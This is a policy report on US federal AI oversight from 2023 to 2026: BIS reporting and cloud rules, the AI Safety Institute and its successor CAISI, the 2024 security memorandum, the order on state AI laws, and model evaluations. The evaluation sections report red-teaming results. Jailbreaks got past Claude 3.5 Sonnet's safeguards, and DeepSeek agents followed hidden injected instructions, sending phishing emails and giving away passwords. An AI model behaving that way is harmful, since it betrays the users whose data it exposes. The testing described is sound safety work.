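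The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was more concerned about who would do the reporting. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties, and a larger role for outside evaluators. Under the rule BIS proposed, the bureau would have depended mainly on what each company chose to test and how candidly it described the results. An employee who thought a report was misleading would have had no dedicated way to tell BIS.

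### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The developer reports would not have covered a foreign company that trained a model abroad on rented American computers. Biden addressed this in another part of section 4.2. On 29 January 2024, three days after sending out the survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined his instruction with an older one from President Trump. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump had ordered Commerce to propose that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and quickly replacing them when caught.

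American cloud companies would have had to check who their foreign customers were, and make sure foreign firms reselling their services did the same. They would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, said that a company would have to report if it knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one, and could not avoid this duty by deliberately remaining ignorant.

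The order's interim test for foreign customers' models was narrower than the one for American developers. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the order's size threshold, while an American developer had to report if either its model or its cluster was large enough.

Besides giving Commerce information, this rule would have let the Secretary, after an investigation, prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for foreign persons who used American services for malicious cyber activity, or for customers in countries where many people did so. Commerce based this power on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency, so it did not depend on how broadly the Defense Production Act applied. Alan Estevez, who led the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's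 announcement that the proposal put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice".

Companies and others had commented on the identity checks in 2021, when Commerce first asked for views. Some doubted the checks would stop capable hackers, who could evade them. Others warned that restrictions would drive customers to foreign cloud companies. Commerce responded by letting providers adapt their checks to their size and risks, and offering exemptions to those with strong security practices.

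### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to collect the reports. The survey power in section 705 remained, as did the 2012 order that delegated it to Commerce. In March 2026 Trump amended the 2012 order through *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026).

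BIS did not finish the reporting rule before the revocation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the quarterly reports never began.

The cloud proposal lost part of its legal basis because its section on AI training rested on Biden's order. The identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order, which he left in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Commerce could in principle have finalized the identity checks alone, but it would have learned only who was renting American computers, not who was using them to train a large model.

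## The AI Safety Institute and the October 2024 security memorandum

While BIS was writing a rule to make developers report on their models, NIST persuaded two of them to volunteer models for testing, which its new AI Safety Institute carried out. In October 2024 President Biden made the institute the AI industry's main government contact for testing and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department much of the classified work.

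### A testing body without regulatory power

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023, according to a timeline that NIST (2024) showed its outside advisers. Commerce chose the institute's leaders in February 2024 and published its strategy in May, the news site MeriTalk reported. The institute would test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and coordinate research. The consortium of outside organizations that supported it included some of the companies whose models it might test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as members.

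Like the rest of NIST, the institute could not order a company to do anything, and Biden could not have given it that power by executive order. BIS could require companies to answer a survey, but the answers would include only what the companies knew and wrote down, and testers need the model itself. A regulator would also have had little to enforce in 2023, because there was no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is the kind of measurement problem NIST ordinarily works on.

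The White House had relied on companies' promises before. By August 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had accepted a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies. Such a memorandum normally records what both sides intend to do and is not legally enforceable. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. Access after release would let testers study the version that people were using. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute.

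NIST's announcement mentioned no deadline for handing over a model and no minimum testing period. It also mentioned no duty to wait for the results before release or to act on them.

The agreements also did not provide for telling the public about the tests. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it published a system card, a document describing how it had tested the model. OpenAI mentioned in the card that the American and British institutes had evaluated a version of o1, but added that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published their own account almost two weeks later.

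### The first joint tests

The two institutes' first results are not a guide to AI in 2026, because developers have since replaced both of the tested models with far more capable ones. But the results show what government testers could learn from a short period of access.

The institutes began with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and they tried to get around its safeguards. For comparison, they tested the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a report on 19 November.

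In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, carrying out a task in steps. At each step, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

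NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cyber challenges at the level of a security apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
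| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. In the American cyber test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14.

For biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it scored higher than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

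The safeguards did badly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British institute added some of its own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, and that a developer can have other defenses against misuse.

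OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 18 December. They did not test safeguards this time, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the models they compared o1 with.

The American institute gave o1 the same set of 40 cyber challenges from professional hacking competitions. In each one, the model had to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. It had ten attempts, and the testers counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure suits the threat because an attacker can often retry easily. It also produces higher scores than counting a single attempt would. For example, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once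 in ten independent attempts.

By this measure o1 solved 18 challenges (45 percent), while the best comparison models solved 14 (35 percent). o1 solved every challenge the others did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

In the British institute's 47 cyber challenges, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. On the challenges suited to a technical person without security skills, o1 solved 79 percent and Sonnet 90 percent. At apprentice level, o1's score is 46 percent in the summary of the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI 2024) but 36 percent in the detailed results. Sonnet's is 46 percent in both. Which model looked more dangerous therefore depended partly on the challenges. The early version of o1 also had trouble formatting its commands, and the testers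 had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors.

In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe to release, and they repeated the warning for o1. They had little time for testing and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. The standard error on o1's 45 percent was about eight points. The British cyber challenges included only two at expert level and none at the level of state hackers, so the institutes could learn little from them about the most serious attacks.

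### How Biden divided the testing

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and covered far more than testing. Section 3.3 set out the division of testing work, which applied to general-purpose models that performed near the best of the time on widely accepted public benchmarks. Unlike the reporting requirement, it did not depend on the computing power used in training.

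Sections 3.3(c) and (e) of the memorandum made Commerce, acting through the institute, the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing before and after release. Commerce also had to lead unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously. Where appropriate, these tests also had to cover risks to civil rights and privacy. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer and recommending fixes. The institute also had to write guidance for developers, building on drafts such as NIST's July 2024 draft on managing misuse.

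Under section 3.3(d) of the memorandum, an agency could still test any model it was considering buying, even before public release. The institute had no part in judging whether a model was fit for military or intelligence use.

Under section 3.3(f)(ii) of the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center had to develop fast, classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if someone misused it. It had to coordinate this work with the AI Safety Institute.

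Section 3.3(f)(iii) of the memorandum gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear and radiological risk, in both classified and unclassified tests. The department had to complete initial tests of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It had to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable.

**Chemical and biological weapons, 3.3(g).** The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute had to write a joint plan for the classified tests, which no single agency led. The plan had to include ways to keep other countries from mistaking a test for weapons research.

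Section 3.3(f)(i) of the memorandum required every agency that ran or paid for safety tests to give the institute the results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information.

The main deadlines, counted from the date of signature, were:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA to be able to run classified cyber tests; Energy to seek the same ability for nuclear risks |
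| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | The institute to pursue tests of at least two unreleased frontier models and issue its guidance; Energy to finish its initial tests of a model |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Joint plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | First yearly reports on test results from the institute and Energy to the President; Energy to start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

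### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the agencies' specialists together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it. The first members were the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They would develop new tests, assess risks jointly and try to break models' safeguards, on subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

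The institute had access to the models through its agreements with developers, while the other members had specialists who knew how real attacks and weapons work. The o1 evaluation combined this access and expertise. The institute ran the cyber challenges and kept transcripts of every step. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts with the institute's staff and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses would mean in practice. The specialists could presumably draw on classified experience for these judgments without writing it down.

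Testing with classified questions is harder to arrange. The developer may be able to see the questions if the model runs on its own computers, but if the government copies the model onto its secure computers, the developer has to trust the government with its most valuable property. Biden's memorandum therefore required the Energy Department to set up technical and legal means of moving companies' models quickly and securely to its testing facilities. The agreements that the center renegotiated by May 2026 support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

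The taskforce relied on its members to lend people and equipment. The institute could chair meetings but could not order the NSA to send an analyst. Even so, agencies kept joining, and by May 2026 more than ten were taking part.

### What the line between classified and unclassified testing settled

Biden's division of AI testing resembled the division of computer security that Congress had made between NIST and the NSA in 1987. But the same AI model could undergo both kinds of test, whereas each computer had fallen under only one agency.

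The memorandum settled which agency a developer should contact. Without it, several agencies might have approached the same company separately, each asking for early access. The division of work also let the institute test more openly. Its cyber and biology tests used public questions, so other researchers could repeat them once the model was available. Public questions are less reliable, however, because their answers may appear in a model's training data. The British institute wrote many of its own challenges partly to avoid this problem. Classified questions also avoid it and can draw on secret knowledge of real threats, but outsiders cannot check them.

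The memorandum did not specify whose judgment would prevail if the institute's tests and the NSA's disagreed. For example, a model might have done poorly on the institute's public cyber challenges, while the NSA's classified tests showed that it could break into well-defended networks. The institute would have been responsible for warning the developer, but the developer could have ignored the warning, since all of the testing was voluntary.

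The institute might not have known enough to give a useful warning. The 30-day rule on sharing results did not override secrecy rules, so institute staff without the right clearance could not have seen the details of a flaw. Most of the developer's engineers could not have seen them either, and would have struggled to fix the flaw without them.

An agency could also bypass the institute by treating a test as part of a purchase. For example, the Defense Department could ask a company for early access to a model it might buy, and the company would have a commercial reason to agree. It is unclear whether the department would have had to share the results, because the 30-day rule covered "safety testing and evaluations" and Biden did not define how these differed from procurement tests.

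### What happened to the memorandum after January 2025

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, a month before the first of the main testing deadlines. Agencies had to report to the President but did not have to publish their reports, so outsiders could not readily tell how much of the work the agencies finished.

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day but left the memorandum in place. The legal research institute LawAI had pointed out after the election that national security policy usually changes less between administrations than other policy does. A few days after the revocation, Trump ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's order to find any that conflicted with Trump's aim of American dominance in AI (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). The memorandum was one of the actions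 taken under the order, which had called for it. But in April 2025 the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) still described the memorandum as in effect.

Trump rescinded the October 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. It mainly concerns the military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI, so leaving Commerce out did not end the center's work with developers. Commerce had already used its own authority to designate the center as the industry's main contact. But the new memorandum has no equivalent of the President's earlier instruction that other agencies share their test results with the center within 30 days.

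Trump gave the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. He also told the War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to partner with willing companies to protect their AI technology. These partnerships may include joint exercises to find a system's flaws. The agencies have to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable", so a company may again have to deal with several of them at once.

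## The new mandate of 2025 and work with civilian agencies

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it six tasks, some of them meant to help American companies compete abroad. The center kept most of the institute's testing work. Over the next year it began working with agencies that buy AI or fund research. President Trump separately asked Commerce to identify state AI laws that he considered harmful.

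### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick complained of censorship and regulations imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never regulated anyone. In the same statement, he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

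The six tasks in the Department of Commerce statement are clearer:

| Task from June 2025 | Compared with the institute's earlier work |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, with more emphasis on security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks | Kept |
| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Mostly new, since the institute's published tests were of American models |
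| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | New |
| Develop and run tests with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and intelligence agencies | Kept; the institute already chaired the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and seek US dominance of international standards | New |

Lutnick's list of subjects for the center left out two that President Biden had assigned to the institute in his October 2024 memorandum: models that act autonomously, and risks to civil rights and privacy. Trump did not rescind that memorandum until June 2026, so for a year the center still had a presidential instruction to cover both.

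Lutnick also did not define the "demonstrable risks" he told the center to focus on. Focusing on them could keep a small staff from spending time on speculation, but testers also examine unreleased models to find dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. A model's ability to evade human control might or might not count as a demonstrable risk.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025. The plan called for the center to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, and to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

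The plan also gave related work to other agencies. With the center's help, Homeland Security was to set up a body for sharing information about AI threats. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, was to build a set of tools for purchasing AI. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties. The plan also called on the Labor and Commerce Departments to use discretionary funds to retrain workers, according to *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block.

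The plan's proposals were recommendations, mostly without deadlines, and the White House could not give the center a larger budget without Congress. But the plan gave the center a reason to work with agencies that had no security mission, because it asked NIST and the center to publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems themselves.

### Evaluating the AI that agencies buy

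In March 2026 the center signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA, which runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models from different companies. A benefits office may learn little from a model's high score on a public benchmark about whether the model can summarize its case files correctly. The center therefore agreed to help GSA and its partner agencies design tests based on the work their employees do, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

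GSA conducts the evaluations. It says the center supplies software tools and advice on methods, including how to choose benchmarks and interpret scores. Each agency still decides what to buy. GSA and the center promised evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies, but their March announcements did not include any finished ones.

USAi has spread quickly. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. This growth is weak evidence of what the center contributed, because GSA launched the platform in 2025, before GSA and the center began working together.

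The Office of Management and Budget sets the government-wide rules for using and buying AI, mainly in two memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 and M-25-22. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* describes the agency's response to them. But when NIST and GSA announced their arrangement, they cited the AI Action Plan, not the memoranda. An agency that ignored the center's advice would therefore probably break no purchasing rule.

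The arrangement could also draw the center into political disputes. FedScoop noted that the administration was trying to tighten control over AI outputs that did not fit its policies. Testing whether a model's answers are politically acceptable would be much harder for NIST to defend as neutral than ordinary measurement work, such as testing whether a model summarizes documents accurately. The March announcements mention performance, security and functionality, but not political content.

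### Standards for AI agents

The center announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Agents that manage a user's email or buy goods create problems that chatbots mostly do not. A shop needs to know whether an agent represents the customer and how much it may spend. An attacker might hide instructions in an email that the agent reads. Agents from different companies also need common ways to exchange information.

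NIST and the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, divided the work on standards for AI agents. NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also develops security tests and researches how an agent can prove its identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the foundation funds open-source software, including the protocols agents use to communicate. Industry leads the writing of the standards, so neither agency can impose one.

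The first documents were mostly calls for public input. In January 2026 the center requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, with responses due on 9 March, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards. NIST's computing laboratory published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization and took comments until 2 April. The center also planned to hold meetings, starting in April, about what kept particular industries from adopting AI, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

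*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May the center had also sought comments on draft practices for automated benchmark testing. Standards bodies often take years to agree, so it would not have been surprising if no agent standards were finished that spring. Without finished standards, companies were left to deploy agents under their own rules.

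### Testing without exposing confidential data

A developer may refuse to hand over a model, and a hospital or security agency may refuse to hand over the data needed to test it. On 27 March 2026 the center announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for this problem.

OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets an outside researcher send analysis code to the organization that holds the data. The organization can inspect the code, run it on its own computers and return only the approved result. For example, the researcher could learn, without seeing any patient's record, that a model answered 62 percent of a set of medical questions correctly.

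This still requires trust. Someone has to check that the code cannot leak the data, and the researcher has to trust that the organization ran it on the right model and data. Testing a secret model with secret questions is harder, because the computer that runs the test normally has access to both. More advanced methods can encrypt data during the calculation or isolate it in special hardware, but they can be slow or require trust in the hardware's maker.

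The center and OpenMined do the research together, and developers and data owners decide whether to take part in an evaluation. The center expects the work to inform voluntary standards and improve measurements of AI's effects, including those on workers' productivity. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced plans but reported no results.

### The order on state AI laws

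Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially new ones, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order, as published in the Federal Register (2025), did not cancel any state law. It gave four federal agencies tasks that might lead to that result:

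| Agency | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department later sued over Colorado's AI law |
| Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 24 April, with no sign of it in late November |
| Commerce | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 | Not issued by 30 September |
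| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July for public comment |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws | Begin within 90 days of Commerce's evaluation | Still waiting for the evaluation in March |

Under the order, Commerce had to identify, at a minimum, state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure laws matter most for frontier AI. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Commerce might list. Looking for state reporting laws to challenge was a change for Commerce, which under Biden had tried to make frontier developers report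 to the federal government.

The missing evaluation held up other work. According to Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days do not begin until Commerce publishes the evaluation. The Justice Department did not wait for it before suing over Colorado's law. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

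Commerce did not respond when Axios asked in April about its two overdue tasks (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's main federal attempts to override state laws: an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and the trade commission's proposed statement. It did not mention a list from Commerce, which suggests the department still had not published one.

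### The broadband money

Commerce's other overdue task concerned a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce office that runs the program, expected about $21 billion to remain after it approved every state's construction plan. Trump wanted to deny states with laws on Commerce's list the "non-deployment" part, which states can spend on things like training workers and connecting patients to doctors.

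This could be a strong incentive. Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and had nearly $200 million left for other purposes. But a state cannot weigh losing that money against the benefits of an AI law until it knows whether Commerce objects to the law.

The communications office issued a notice on 3 September 2026, but it covered only a new round of construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). That round could take about nine months and use up to $2.4 billion. The next day, the office said that further guidance was not coming right away, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. A spokesperson said the office first wanted a better idea of the new round's cost, according to Broadband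 Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’* (2026). On 30 September, six senators from both parties were still asking Lutnick for the guidance, which he had said in April would take a couple of months.

The AI condition would also face a legal challenge. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that the broadband law lets the communications office consider a state's AI policy when judging whether the state's spending plan serves the public interest. A state could answer that Congress wanted to connect homes to the internet and never mentioned AI laws. Courts generally require Congress to state grant conditions clearly and relate them to a program's purpose. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he told Commerce to explain in its notice how differing state AI laws threatened broadband construction.

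### Promoter, contact point and tester

The center's tasks can also conflict with each other. If it finds that an American model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, its role as a tester is to report this accurately. But a foreign government might then cite the finding to justify a regulation that the center is supposed to oppose, and the developer might be less willing to share its next model.

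The conflict is smaller with foreign models whose weights are public, because the center can download them without the developer's permission and has no duty to promote them. Even if the center tests every model honestly, it may find it easier to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones.

The case for combining the roles is that developers share more with an agency they trust. In May 2026, when the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said that developers often gave the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can learn more from such a model because refusals do not hide what it can do. NIST also said the agreements encouraged companies to improve their products voluntarily. These are advantages, but NIST did not explain how the center would handle a finding that hurt an American company's business.

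Companies may also cooperate for commercial reasons. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the new agreements were a form of "political insurance" for businesses choosing an AI supplier. A customer could therefore mistake a testing agreement for government approval of the model, even though a company can sign the agreement before the center has tested anything.

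Patience acknowledged that this insurance has limits. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was working with the center. The center can offer a developer a cooperative relationship with Commerce, but it cannot promise the same treatment from the rest of the government.

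## What the center's tests measured and found, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026 the center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published five assessments of Chinese AI models. The best American models came out ahead in all five. They led by a few points on science and mathematics questions, and by much more on hacking and long programming tasks. CAISI also ran dozens of evaluations under its agreements with American developers, but few of those results are public.

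### How a test runs

CAISI downloads open-weight models, whose weights anyone can copy, and runs them on its own cloud servers. It reaches closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, through online services. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives the fullest public account of the method, distinguishes between training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate software that blocks them. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities on versions without the blocking software, so their hacking scores describe versions that ordinary customers cannot get. It used the versions on public sale to test how well the models resisted misuse.

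CAISI then chooses tasks from public benchmarks and some private tests it built. The answers to the private tests are less likely to be in a model's training data. In PortBench, one of the private tests, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks determine whether the new version works.

For tasks with many steps, CAISI connects the model to software that runs its commands and returns the results, as the American and British institutes did in their 2024 tests. It also limits how much text each model can use, because a model that works longer usually scores higher. The limit on PortBench is a million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23 percent, and every token it reads, whether new or reread, counts another 2 percent. A model would use up this budget if it wrote 400,000 tokens and read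 18.5 million, of which a million were new.

Most scores are the percentage of tasks solved, with a standard error that estimates how much the result might vary by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, each with a standard error of two points. The half-point gap is too small to show which model is better. Before relying on its test set-up, CAISI checked that it could reproduce scores reported by GLM-5.2's developer.

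### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI's first assessment of Chinese models covered DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

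That phrase covers gaps of very different sizes in the scores CAISI (2025) published in December. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, the best American model scored 66.7 percent and V3.1 scored 54.8. The American model led by 12 percentage points, which means it solved 22 percent more tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and V3.1 solved 40 percent. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 trailed the best American model by only about one point.

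DeepSeek's models did worst on security. In one set of tests, CAISI ran each model as an agent and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed those instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models did. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

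CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. To measure adoption, it tracked downloads of DeepSeek models, which had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers, or never run it at all. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use was hard to track.

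Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The hacking and security results support him, but the knowledge scores do not. Hartford, a developer of open models, objected to the report's whole framing in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, pointing out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair correction to anyone who read the report as an accusation of spying, but an agent that gives away passwords is still a problem for the company using it, even if DeepSeek never intended it.

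### Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than V3.1. It solved 56.2 percent of the SWE-bench bugs and, like V3.1, 40 percent of the Cybench challenges. It scored 93.1 percent on mathematics problems from a Stanford student tournament, higher than every American model in the comparison.

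The political results depended heavily on the language of the questions. When the questions were in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points that CAISI checked for. The figure was 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the slant. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these percentages cannot be compared with DeepSeek's. The later assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no political test.

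### DeepSeek V4 Pro: from scores to "8 months"

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) wrote that the model's capabilities lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. It derived that figure from these scores, most of them percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
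| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics (SMT) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
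| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

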